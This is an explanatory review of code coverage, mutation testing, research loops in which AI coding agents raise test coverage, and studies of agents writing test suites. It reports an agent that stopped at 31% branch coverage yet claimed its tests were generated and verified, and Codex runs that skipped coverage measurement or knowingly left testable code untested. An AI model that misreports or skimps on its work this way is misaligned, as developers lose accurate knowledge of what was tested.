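# Coverage-driven test loops run by AI coding agents: whether they make software more reliable, and what coverage misses

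## What code coverage measures and what else a test needs

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs at least once during testing. Programmers have measured it for decades, mainly to find code that no test runs. It is easy to measure, and people like to set targets for it.

AI coding agents are language models that can edit files, run commands and read the output. Developers and researchers now have them work in cycles, writing tests, running a coverage tool to measure which code ran, and using the gaps to decide what to test next. Coverage usually goes up, but the software doesn't necessarily become more reliable, because a test can run a faulty line of code and still pass.

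### Lines, branches and conditions

Line coverage counts the lines that the tests run. Many researchers count statements instead, but the difference rarely matters. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, counts the outcomes of decisions, so the tests have to make the condition of an `if` both true and false. This is stricter than line coverage when the `if` has no `else`, because one test in which the condition is true runs every line but leaves the false case untested.

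Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a machine might have to stop if its door is open or its temperature is above 90 degrees. Two tests with the door closed, one at 60 degrees and one at 95, produce both outcomes and so complete branch coverage, although neither opens the door. MC/DC also requires a test with the door open at 60 degrees. Testing every combination would take four tests, and that number doubles with each added condition, while MC/DC can often be met with one more test than there are conditions. The avionics standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, as Inozemtseva and Holmes note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014).

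### Counting and merging

To measure coverage, a developer makes an instrumented build, a version of the program in which the compiler has added a counter to each stretch of code. The counter goes up by one each time that code runs. When the program ends, it writes the counts to a file, and a reporting tool matches them to the source code and marks the lines with a count of zero. With the Clang compiler for C and C++, two extra command-line options are enough to produce this build, according to Trail of Bits' *Coverage Analysis*, a set of instructions that the security firm publishes for coding agents.

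The same instructions list ways to get a misleading number. Heavy compiler optimisation can delete code before coverage is measured. Including the test scaffolding in the report inflates the percentage. A crash can stop the program before it writes any coverage data.

A test suite (a collection of tests for one program) often runs in several parts, and somebody then has to merge the coverage reports. The merging tool adds up the number of times each line ran and counts the line as covered if the total is above zero. Suppose a program has ten lines, run A covers lines 1 to 6, and run B covers lines 4 to 8. Together they cover lines 1 to 8, or 80%. Adding the two percentages would give 110% and averaging them would give 55%, neither of which is the combined coverage. Run B covered half the program but added only two lines to the merged total, since run A had already reached the other three.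 Some tools merge runs automatically. For example, the GCC compiler's counters accumulate in the same files from run to run until somebody deletes them. An agent that forgets to delete them may credit its new tests with lines that only its old ones reached.

In a coverage loop, an agent writes tests, runs them on the instrumented build, and adds the execution counts to those from earlier rounds. It then finds the lines or branches that no test has run yet and writes the next tests to reach them. The loop ends when coverage reaches a target or plateaus, or when the budget runs out. Research systems differ mostly in how they choose which uncovered code to target and what they show the model about it.

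### A shipping fee that is wrong at one total

A shop charges 5 for shipping, and its rule is that shipping is free from a total of 50. The code looks like this:

```
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The programmer wrote "more than 50" where the rule needs "at least 50", so the shop wrongly charges a fee to a customer who spends exactly 50.

The function passes two tests, one with a total of 40 and an expected fee of 5, the other with a total of 60 and an expected fee of 0. Together, the tests run every line and produce both outcomes of the `if`. They also satisfy MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition. Coverage is 100% on all three measures, but the bug is still there. A loop that aims only at coverage would stop at this point.

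With a total of 50, the program returns a fee of 5, but the rule sets the fee at 0. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs ...*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) define a test *t* as triggering a fault if output(faulty program, *t*) ≠ output(correct program, *t*). A test with a total of 50 therefore triggers the fault, but the fault may still go unnoticed.

The test also needs an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. It is usually an assertion with an expected value. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides a test into an input, the program under test, its output and the oracle, and calls the oracle the difficult part because it has to draw on some knowledge of the right answer. In the shop example, one possible source of that knowledge is the program itself. If someone runs the function with 50, sees 5 and writes 5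 into the test as the expected value, the test passes despite the bug. The other source is the shop's rule, which gives 0. With 0 as the expected value, the test fails and reveals the bug.

Hamidi and colleagues therefore define detection separately. A test detects a fault if it triggers the fault and output(faulty program, *t*) ≠ oracle(*t*). A suite can therefore never detect more faults than it triggers, and it may detect far fewer. In AI-written code, they measured a more than tenfold gap between faults triggered and faults detected.

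### Mutants, and the one that is correct

Another way to judge a test suite is to plant faults and see whether any test fails. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change. A test kills the mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave like the original on every input. For instance, if all totals are whole numbers, changing `total > 50` to `total >= 51` makes an equivalent mutant.

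Four other mutants of the shipping function each make one change: returning 1 instead of 0, returning 6 instead of 5, replacing `>` with `<`, or replacing `>` with `>=`. The tests at 40 and 60 kill all but the `>=` mutant, which differs from the program only at a total of 50, so the mutation score is 75%. So far this is an improvement on coverage, because the surviving mutant shows that no test uses a total of 50.

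But the `>=` mutant is the correct program, so a test can kill it only by passing on the faulty version and failing on the correct one. The test with the copied value does this.

| Total | Expected fee | Result on the program (`>`) | Result on the mutant (`>=`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | pass | pass |
| 60 | 0 | pass | pass |
| 50 | 5, copied from the program | pass | fail |
| 50 | 0, taken from the rule | fail | pass |

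With the copied value, the suite reaches 100% coverage and a mutation score of 100%, and customers still pay the wrong fee. The suite is now in the way of a repair, too: if someone corrects the comparison, a test will fail, and the correction will look like a mistake. The test that expects 0 would not even enter the calculation. Mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the unchanged program, and this excludes the very tests that expose an existing bug, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*

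They also give a real example from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. A method there is meant to check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, but a faulty version returned false whenever one was stored as a `String` and the other as a `StringBuilder`. Given the corrected code, a language model wrote a test asserting that "abc" as a `String` equals "abc" as a `StringBuilder`. When the same model was given the faulty code with the same prompt template, it wrote a test asserting that they are not equal, which passes and covers the faulty line.

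Copying the expected value is reasonable for regression testing. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop do it by design. They record the program's current behaviour, on the assumption that it is correct, so that a test will fail if a later change breaks something. This goes wrong when the code already has a bug. The paper cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

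### What a full coverage report leaves open

If we delete the assertions from the tests at 40 and 60, so that they call the function and ignore the result, coverage stays at 100% because the counters record only execution. A coverage report therefore doesn't show whether a test's expected values are wrong or missing.

Coverage also doesn't record which inputs the tests tried on a covered line. The final `return 5` is correct for a total of 40 and wrong for 50, but a single test at 40 marks the line as covered. Stricter coverage helps only when the untested input takes a different path through the code, and 50 takes the same path as 40.

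Suppose the shop also has a rule that members always ship free, but nobody programmed it. The function has no information about membership, so a member with a total of 40 pays 5 for shipping. No uncovered line reveals this, because coverage is a percentage of the code that exists. Mutation testing misses it too, because there is no line to change. To find the omission, somebody has to start from the list of rules and write a test for each.

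Other faults lie in how working parts are connected. If a coupon takes 20% off a basket of 60, leaving 48, the shop's rule may apply to the discounted total. The coupon function and a corrected fee function can both be right, with full coverage from their own tests, while the checkout code passes 60 to the fee function instead of 48. Tests of the checkout page may replace either function with a mock, a stand-in for a real component. A mock that returns the same fee for any total would hide this fault, and each part would still show full coverage.

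Coverage also doesn't measure timing. If two customers buy the last item at the same moment, both requests may check the stock before either reduces it, and the shop sells one item twice. Tests with one customer already run all of those lines, and coverage doesn't record how requests interleave. A fee calculation that takes three seconds also has the same coverage as one that takes three milliseconds.

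### The argument over whether coverage predicts anything

One invented function proves that fully covered code can still contain a bug, but it can't show how common this is. Researchers can measure whether test suites with higher coverage generally catch more faults. If so, coverage might be worth pursuing despite what it misses.

The best-known attempt is the 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes. They took five large open-source Java projects: Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents; the Closure compiler for JavaScript; the database HSQLDB; the charting library JFreeChart; and Joda Time, which handles dates. The largest had 724,000 lines of code. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from the tests each project's developers had written, with a thousand suites of each size and 31,000 in all. They then measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

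Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage correlated strongly with the share of all mutants killed when they ignored suite size. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, and it ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants, so the researchers also compared suites of equal size. The correlation fell in every case and was low to moderate overall. In Joda Time it fell from 0.80 or more to practically zero, and in Apache POI from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than statement coverage. The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective, and that a fixed percentage is a poor target.

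They acknowledged weaknesses in the design. The faults were mutants, and they had to treat every mutant that a project's full suite failed to kill as equivalent, which was 35% of the mutants in Apache POI. Zhang et al. later compared such measures against real faults. They found that mutation score was among the best, but that using mutants in place of real faults overstates a suite's effectiveness by more than 20%.

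*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, reported a seemingly opposite result. Across more than 200 Java projects, each with one developer-written suite, statement coverage accounted for 94% of the variation in mutation score (R² = 0.94). The researchers forced their fitted line through zero, which tends to inflate R², but the rank correlation was also high, at 0.82. Inozemtseva and Holmes had compared many suites for one program, while Gopinath and colleagues asked what a developer with a single suite can infer from its coverage. They found that a developer can infer quite a lot when the comparison is across projects that range from barely tested to thoroughly tested.

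Another objection concerns one of the scores in the Inozemtseva and Holmes study. Besides the share of all mutants that a suite killed, they reported a normalised score, which was the share killed among mutants on the lines that the suite ran. This score had the lowest correlations with coverage. A blog post, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), gives the example of tests that kill every mutant on every line they run. Any suite of such tests would have a normalised score of 100%, whether it covered a tenth of the program or all of it. The score would therefore not correlate with coverage, even though coverage would determine how many mutants a suite killed. The argument seems right, but Inozemtseva and Holmes intended the normalised score to measure how thoroughly a suite tests the code it runs, and a weak correlation still means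 that coverage reveals little about that thoroughness.

Six years later, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, published the fullest reanalysis, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue against holding suite size constant in this way, because developers do not aim to write exactly 100 tests or choose them at random. Size and coverage also rise together, so fixing either one is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection.

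They also point out a statistical limit on studies that check whether a suite detects one particular real fault. In one of their examples, 23 out of 6,068 tests detect the fault, so a random tenth of the tests will contain at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time (roughly 1 − 0.9²³). When nearly every suite detects the fault, the results hardly vary, and even a perfect relationship would show a correlation of no more than 0.56. The objection to random suites of fixed size also applies to the 2014 study, but this ceiling does not apply directly, because that study scored suites on thousands of mutants rather than on a single yes or no.

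Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison on 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it covered something new. These suites detected faults more often than random suites of the same size, and until there was nothing new to cover, they did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants. After that, switching to tests chosen to kill mutants worked best. The results support coverage loops, which select tests in much the same way. But developers had written the tests in this study, and for every fault the collection contained at least one test known to detect it. An agent in a loop has to work out the expected values itself.

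Evidence from user-reported bugs is less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects. The number of reported bugs is a crude measure, though, because a popular project gets more bug reports than an obscure one regardless of its tests.

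The closest evidence on tests written by language models is the replication by Zhao and colleagues. They had 11 models, most from 2025, write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. Each model worked once from the corrected method and once from the faulty one. Suite size mattered little. When working from the corrected code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more bugs (r = 0.86, though with only 13 data points). Among suites from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2.

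Weak correlations of this sort may arise partly because coverage is often close to its maximum, which leaves too little difference between test suites to rank them. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage is near 100% for most suites while mutation scores vary, and the correlation between the two is 0.11.

When the models in the Java replication worked from the faulty code, coverage was weakly related to bug detection in every analysis by Zhao and colleagues, including across models. An agent is in the same position when it tests code it has just written or code that somebody suspects is wrong. It cannot assume that the program's output is correct, and higher coverage is little indication that its tests will find the bug.

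## Three research loops that raise coverage, and where they level off

A test can't trigger a fault in code it never runs, so a loop that reaches more code removes one obstacle to finding faults. Three recent research systems try to do this for Python programs. TestForge gives the model every line that the tests have missed. TestWeaver takes one missed line at a time and shows the model how close an earlier test came to it. CovQValue has the model compare several plans before running one. All three raise coverage, but their gains slow well before they have covered all the code.

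### Handing over the whole coverage report

Jain and Le Goues (2025), in *TestForge*, wanted a loop cheap enough to use on long source files. Their system takes one file and produces a test suite for it:

1. The system sends the file to a language model, GPT-4o, and asks for a test suite. The model gets no examples and no feedback at this point.
2. The model then works on that first suite as an agent. In each iteration it takes one action, such as viewing part of a file, editing the tests or running a command.
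3. When the agent runs the tests, it gets back the full output, including error messages, and a coverage report that lists every line the tests missed.
4. Before its next action, the agent has to write down what the output means and what to do about it. If three tests fail and two lines are uncovered, it should plan to repair the three tests and add one for the two lines.
5. The loop ends when the agent exits or after 25 iterations.

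Earlier loops mostly worked on one method at a time. The files in this experiment contain 58 methods on average, so working through them separately takes many requests. With the full list of missed lines, the agent can write several tests in one iteration. TestForge cost $0.63 per file. Jain and Le Goues estimate that CoverUp, an earlier Python loop that repeatedly asks for tests of uncovered lines, costs about $2 per file. They left it out of their comparison because running it would have cost $2,400.

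The benchmark, TestGenEval, has 1,210 source files from 11 large open-source projects, and the baseline is GPT-4o's first answer without feedback. Line coverage rose from 34.8% to 44.4%, and the mutation score from 18.4% to 33.8%. For one file from the data library xarray, the first answer had 18 tests and covered 68.9% of the lines. The agent repaired a faulty test and added 16 more, raising coverage to 81.4%.

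Much of the gain may come from repairing broken tests rather than from the coverage report. Only passing tests count towards coverage, and the share of files with at least one passing test rose from 64.0% to 84.3%. If files without a passing test count as zero, average coverage among the rest was about 54% for the first answers (34.8 ÷ 0.640) and 53% for the finished suites (44.4 ÷ 0.843). This comparison probably understates the loop's benefit slightly, because the files that gained their first passing test during the loop are likely to be the harder ones. On a subset of 45 files, where nearly every first answer already contained a passing test, coverage rose from 54% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jain and Le Goues did not run the loop without the coverage report, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback.

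The repairs also bring back the problem of copied expected values. Jain and Le Goues point out that a failed assertion often displays the output the test should expect, which makes the test easier to fix, but that output comes from the program itself.

Coverage rose by almost 10 percentage points in the first ten iterations and only slowly after that. Jain and Le Goues suggest that anyone on a tight budget could stop after ten, which would halve the cost and give up only a little coverage.

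### Why repeating "cover line N" stops working

The first tests in a loop cover the code that runs on ordinary input. The remaining lines tend to run only under an unusual combination of conditions, and the model has to work out an input that satisfies all of them. To do this, it has to follow the program's execution step by step, which language models often get wrong.

*TestWeaver* (Le, Van and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a short function that computes a score from a list of numbers. One line runs only if the list has at least four numbers and is not in ascending order, no number appears more than twice, and the score at that point is a multiple of five. The list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 meets these conditions. GPT-4o proposed 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 because it miscalculated the score and thought the list was not in ascending order. Of 100 attempts, 9 reached the line. After the researchers removed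 every statement that did not affect whether the line runs, all 100 attempts reached it.

They blame the plateau partly on this weakness and partly on what they call passive feedback. A loop like CoverUp lists the lines that are still uncovered and prompts the model again. The feedback doesn't show where the last test left the path to a line, so the model's next attempt is another guess and often repeats the same mistake. The model may also try to cover several listed lines with one test when that is impossible, for example because two of them are in opposite branches of the same `if`.

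TestWeaver therefore works on one line at a time:

1. The model writes ten tests, and the tool records which lines they miss.
2. For each missed line, the tool extracts a backward slice, meaning the statements that can affect whether the line runs. The model sees only the slice and gets up to six attempts.
3. If these fail, the tool looks for the existing test that came closest. It takes the conditions that control the target line and picks the test that reached the nearest one.
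4. The tool runs this test and writes the values of the variables into the slice as comments.
5. The model explains why the test missed the line and writes a new one. After five failed attempts the tool moves on.

The tool measures closeness in line numbers. Suppose the target is on line 27 and depends on conditions on lines 9, 16 and 24. A test that reached line 24 is 3 lines away, and one that branched away at line 9 is 18 lines away, so the tool picks the test that reached line 24. The comments then show what has to change. If the only test of the shipping function used a total of 40, the model would be given `if total > 50:  # total = 40` and could infer that it needs a larger total.

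Le and colleagues ran TestWeaver on 35 Python projects with about 100,000 lines of code. It reached 68% line coverage, compared with 61% for CoverUp and 46% for CodaMosa, which searches for inputs automatically and calls a language model when the search stalls. All three used DeepSeek V3. The paper gives two different figures for TestWeaver's branch coverage, 54% and 62%, compared with 47% for CoverUp.

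The ten initial tests covered 54% of the lines. The slices raised coverage to 62%, and the closest tests with their recorded values raised it to 68%. Without the closest test, the last stage added nothing and coverage stayed at 62%. Using one randomly chosen test instead gave 65%, and using five gave 64%, which suggests that the relevance of the execution data matters more than the amount.

The difference is clearest in one complicated module of more than 550 lines. Of CoverUp's 120 prompts, 69 added no coverage, including about 30 in a row. CoverUp reached 63% coverage at prompt 98 and got no further. TestWeaver didn't pass 63% until prompt 112, but it reached 75% by prompt 120, and only 15 of its retries added no coverage.

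The last few percentage points of coverage were still expensive. TestWeaver spent $3.93 on the whole benchmark to reach 62% and another $14.79 to reach 68%, or about $2.50 per additional point. CoverUp reached 61% for $4.24, and spending a further $44 did not raise its coverage. TestWeaver covered only about a fifth of the lines that CoverUp consistently missed. TestWeaver also assumes that the current program is correct, because Le and colleagues designed it for regression testing.

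Newer models also benefit from this kind of feedback. *Refining LLM-based Directed Test Input Generation via Runtime Value Feedback* (Han and Hong, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to generate inputs that reach chosen lines in C and C++ programs. When an input misses the line, the model names up to five values, and a debugger reads them from the failed run. In Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, none of the first five inputs got past an opening check in the target function. The debugger showed that a text length was zero. The model corrected this but missed again at a later condition, then reached the line after another round of debugger values. The tool succeeded on three of four such lines, and all four attempts cost $3.26 in total. On one of the three, it first stopped making progress and had to restart without its earlier inputs.

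### Scoring several plans before running one

TestForge and TestWeaver target lines that are not yet covered. Some code can be reached only after several setup steps, which may themselves cover little or nothing new. In the web framework Flask, for instance, a test has to create an application, configure it and define a route before it can exercise the code that handles a request. *Planning to Explore* (Amayuelas, Laakom and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sequence a corridor. A loop that always picks the test with the largest immediate coverage gain does not favor these setup steps.

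Their method, CovQValue, treats testing as the exploration of an unknown environment. The coverage map, which is a record of the branches found so far, stands for what the explorer already knows. In the theory they borrow, the value of an action *a* after a history *h* is

q(h, a) = g(a | h) + γ · E[v(h′)]

Here g is the information that the action should yield immediately, and E[v(h′)] is the expected value of the situation *h′* that it leads to. The factor γ sets how much the future counts. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real program, so CovQValue asks the language model for rough estimates:

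1. The system turns the coverage map into a short text. It gives the number of branches found, the number found in the last step and the earlier tests that found the most, and it adds a warning if coverage has stagnated.
2. The model writes three plans, each with three short test scripts. One plan should concentrate on the main functions, another on error handling, and the third on interactions between parts of the module.
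3. For each plan, the model estimates on a scale from 0 to 50 how many new branches it will reach (g) and how many more it will make reachable later (v). With γ = 0.5, the score is g + 0.5v.
4. The system runs the plan with the highest score, updates the map and starts again. It stops after eight rounds, or 24 scripts.

A plan with estimates of 12 and 20 scores 22. It would beat a plan with estimates of 18 and 4, which scores 20, although the second plan is expected to reach more new branches right away.

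Amayuelas and colleagues tested CovQValue on 140 files from TestGenEval and on 93 modules from nine popular Python packages, with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Large 3. Depending on the model and benchmark, CovQValue covered 40% to 77% more branches than a "greedy" baseline, in which the model writes three scripts and chooses the one it rates most likely to cover new code. In Flask's main module, the baselines covered only 2 branches in 24 scripts, while CovQValue covered 182. These results are based on branch counts, so they can't be compared with the coverage percentages for TestForge or TestWeaver.

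The ablation, which compared versions with different components, is more informative than the headline result. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash on the 93 modules.

| What the system does | Branches found per module |
|---|---|
| Picks one of three scripts at random | 43.2 |
| Lets the model pick (greedy) | 41.8 |
| Shows the model the coverage map | 49.3 |
| Also asks for different kinds of plans | 67.9 |
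| Also scores the plans | 72.4 |

Without coverage feedback, the model's choice of script was no better than chance. With the other two models, greedy and random selection were also always within a few branches of each other. A model can't predict which script will reach a new branch without information about which branches its tests have already reached. In the HTTP module of the Werkzeug library, the first script picked by greedy selection reached 23 branches, and the next 23 scripts, which were small variations on it, reached no new ones.

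The coverage map helped somewhat, but asking for different kinds of tests helped much more. Scoring alone raised coverage by about as much as varying the tests did, but adding scoring to varied tests gained only a few more branches. Looking ahead mattered least, since the system still found 68.6 branches with γ = 0, which ignores future branches, compared with 71.1 at γ = 0.5. That difference is smaller than the standard errors of around 6 branches, so it only weakly supports the theory about corridors.

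The greedy baseline is also easier to beat than its description suggests. Amayuelas and colleagues present it as standard practice and cite CoverUp, but CoverUp shows the model which lines are uncovered and the greedy baseline doesn't. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether CovQValue would beat an ordinary coverage loop. CovQValue itself works with little information. Its map doesn't list the missing branches, and its prompts include at most 2,500 characters of source code, while the modules average about 830 lines.

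The researchers gave every method the same number of script runs, but CovQValue makes three extra model calls per round for scoring, and the researchers don't report monetary costs. Its scripts print their results instead of using assertions to check them, so on their own they reveal only faults that cause an error.

### When to stop

Later rounds also raise coverage less in hardware testing. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write testbenches, programs that feed signals into a simulated chip design and measure how much of it they exercise. A simulation can take hours in industry, so each round needs to be useful. In each round, the model sees the current testbench with its coverage and error log, then writes a complete new version.

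Zhang and colleagues measured the share of 83 designs on which coverage exceeded a threshold set by experts. For their trained model, the share rose from 48.2% with no refinement to 62.7%, 67.5% and 69.2% after one, two and three rounds, gains of 14.5, 4.8 and 1.7 points. They conclude that improvement saturates after two to three rounds, but they ran only three, and the larger model that served as the teacher was still improving. Its share rose from 29.6% to 49.6%, 58.8% and 63.9%, with a gain of 5.1 points in the third round. Later rounds seem to help more when a model starts out weaker.

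A fixed number of rounds is therefore a crude limit. A coverage target alone is no better, because some code can't run on any input, so the loop might never reach the target. The coverage loop in *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stops either when branch coverage reaches a target or when P successive rounds each gain less than ε. The system improves written descriptions of code by checking whether a model can rebuild the code from them, and the loop produces the tests for that check.

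This loop must end. Suppose ε is 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and P is 2. Coverage never falls, because the loop only adds tests, and it can't exceed 100%, so at most 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 rounds can gain 2 points or more. Two rounds in a row that gain less than 2 points stop the loop. In the longest possible run, one such round comes before each of the 50 larger gains, and the loop ends after 100 rounds.

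Real runs should be much shorter. The table shows an invented one with a target of 90%.

| Round | Gain in points | Coverage | Successive rounds below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 55% | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 61% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 62.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 65.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 66.5% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 67% | 2, so the loop stops |

Cheng and colleagues use a target of 90%, an ε of 0.01 and a P of 2. The proof guarantees only that the loop ends, and with such a small P it may end too early. In one CovQValue run on Werkzeug's HTTP module, coverage stayed at 102 branches for three scripts, and then the system found 21 more between scripts 20 and 24. Applied to single scripts, a P of 2 would have ended the run before it found them. A larger P gives the loop more time to get through a stretch without new coverage, but it also allows more of the kind of retries that didn't help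 CoverUp. When coverage levels off, the loop can also switch to another goal, such as killing mutants on lines the tests already cover.

### Simple prompting with newer models

The main objection to elaborate test generators is that better models may not need them. Researchers built many of them for models such as GPT-3.5. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, January 2026) compared four of these generators, running on newer models, with a simple prompt on six complete Java projects containing 393 classes and 3,657 methods.

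The simple prompt contains the code of a class and asks for all the tests needed to cover one of its methods completely. The model then gets up to five chances to repair tests that don't compile or don't pass, but it never sees a coverage report. Among the four generators, CoverUp adds a request for tests of the uncovered lines. HITS has the model divide each method into smaller pieces and writes tests for each piece. SymPrompt works out the possible paths through a method and requests a test for each, and TestSpark adds the code of parent classes to the prompt. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

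| Approach | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITS | 42.4% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 41.0% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 8,413 |
| TestSpark | 23.7% | 16.5% | 13.9% | 7,963 |
| CoverUp | 38.9% | 25.1% | 26.3% | 12,264 |
| Simple prompt for each method | 50.0% | 35.3% | 33.8% | 11,718 |
| Simple prompt for each class | 33.5% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 1,510 |
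| Classes first, then incompletely covered methods | 52.3% | 38.8% | 36.8% | 10,548 |

Prompting for tests one method at a time beat all four generators on every measure of test quality and needed fewer requests than HITS or CoverUp. It also came first with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. With DeepSeek V3 it reached 59.8% line coverage, compared with 48.5% for HITS, the best of the four generators, but all six projects may have been in that model's training data.

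The results differed widely between projects, which the totals don't show. On the Binance connector, CoverUp covered 84% of the lines and the simple prompt covered 50%. On Event-ruler, a library from Amazon, the simple prompt covered 46% and none of the four generators covered more than 16%. The simple prompt had the highest line coverage in three of the six projects, so its lead depends a good deal on which projects the researchers chose.

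It is also less simple than its name suggests, because it includes five rounds of error repair, which may be the feedback that matters most. Even with the repairs, only about half of the tests it produced with GPT-4o-mini passed. CoverUp can measure coverage only when the whole suite passes, which may explain why its extra feedback helped so little here.

Coverage feedback did help with one thing, deciding where to use requests, even though the model received no analysis of how to reach a particular line. The last row of the table shows a two-round coverage loop. The model first writes tests for each whole class, then a coverage tool identifies the methods with uncovered branches, and only those get their own prompts. Compared with prompting for every method, this raised line coverage by 2.3 points and branch coverage by 3.5, with 10% fewer requests.

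The comparison doesn't show whether TestForge, TestWeaver or CovQValue would beat simple prompting, because it includes none of them and its three models all date from 2024. The nearest evidence on a later model is CovQValue's random baseline, which essentially repeats a simple prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash, 40 scripts from that baseline found about 43 branches per module, while CovQValue's first 8 scripts found 58. Repetition alone did not make up for the missing feedback, at least when the prompt covered a whole module rather than one method.

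On this evidence, error messages and a plain list of what is still uncovered are worth providing to any model, because they take little work to produce. Slices and recorded values take more, and seem worthwhile mainly for lines that simpler requests have failed to reach. *ProgramGym* (2026) similarly gives its test-writing agent a short list of targets for the next round, along with the public functions through which it can reach them, and keeps the full coverage report for auditing.

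Current coding agents can run a coverage tool themselves, without a researcher building the loop around them. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents from three companies could run their own tests as they wrote them, and reached similar test quality at very different costs. But an agent that can measure coverage doesn't always do so or act on the result. *SCATE* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, stopped at 31% branch coverage for a Java class and reported that it had generated and verified its tests.

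## Agents that stop testing early

Without a coverage loop, a general coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex decides for itself when to stop testing. It often stops as soon as all its tests pass, even if they leave much of the program untested.

### New test suites for 240 projects

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, a November 2026 study by Gil Pasternak and colleagues at the software company Code Metal. They had agents write test suites for existing programs and, separately, translate test suites from C++ to Rust.

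For the new suites, the researchers collected 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They changed names in the code and removed most of the documentation to make the models less likely to recall the original tests. Then they deleted those tests and had three agents write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The agents had no network access and no token limit.

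Only passing tests counted towards line coverage. The mutation score was based on up to 120 mutants per project. The researchers didn't remove equivalent mutants, so even a perfect suite might score below 100%. The table compares the newly written suites with the developers' original ones, averaged over all 240 projects.

| Who wrote the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests per project | Writing time |
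|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.6% | 81.8% | 299 | 20 minutes |
| Cursor | 91.3% | 77.6% | 162 | 10 minutes |
| Codex | 87.3% | 72.4% | 47 | 2 minutes |
| The project's developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 263 | – |

All three agents did better than the developers, although company codebases often have more mature tests than these projects. The developers' average of 263 tests is also misleading, because they averaged 679 in the Python projects but only 49 in C++ and 60 in Rust.

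The agents differed much more on large projects. On projects of up to 1,000 lines, all three covered about 93% of the lines. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Claude Code covered 90.5%, but Codex covered only 75.5%, close to the developers' 73.0%. Codex's mutation score fell from 83.7% to 54.6%, slightly below the developers' score.

Codex wrote too few tests for large projects. It averaged 32 tests for a small project and 58 for a large one, which had at least five times as much code. It spent less than three minutes on a large project, while Claude Code spent 38 minutes and wrote 503 tests. Codex's individual tests did cover more code, averaging 11.6 lines each, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code's and 8.5 for the developers'.

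### Translating tests from C++ to Rust

Companies that move old C++ code to Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, need tests for the Rust version. Pasternak and colleagues prepared Rust versions of 50 C++ projects. They gave agents both versions of each project, along with the developers' C++ tests, and required the agents to reproduce those tests in Rust.

| Test suite | Program under test | Line coverage | Mutation score |
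|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' original tests | C++ version | 74.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Code's translation | Rust version | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| Cursor's translation | Rust version | 63.8% | 51.3% |
| Codex's translation | Rust version | 61.2% | 48.9% |

These percentages refer to different programs, so the gaps are only a rough measure of what the translations lost. The averages also hide large differences between projects. In 55% of them, the translated suite had a lower mutation score than the original, and in the worst case the score fell by nearly 70%.

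Tests that an agent wrote from the Rust code alone almost always did at least as well as the tests translated from C++. But low coverage in the translated tests is weaker evidence of early stopping than it is in the new suites, because the instructions asked for a faithful copy. An agent that followed them had no reason to test anything the developers had not.

### What a passing run tells an agent

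The researchers also examined the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote new test suites, three runs for each of 225 projects. They found no attempt to measure coverage in 376 runs (55.7%). They found an attempt in 211 runs, but only 99 records show a successful measurement. In 103 runs, Codex left relevant source code unread or knowingly skipped something it could have tested.

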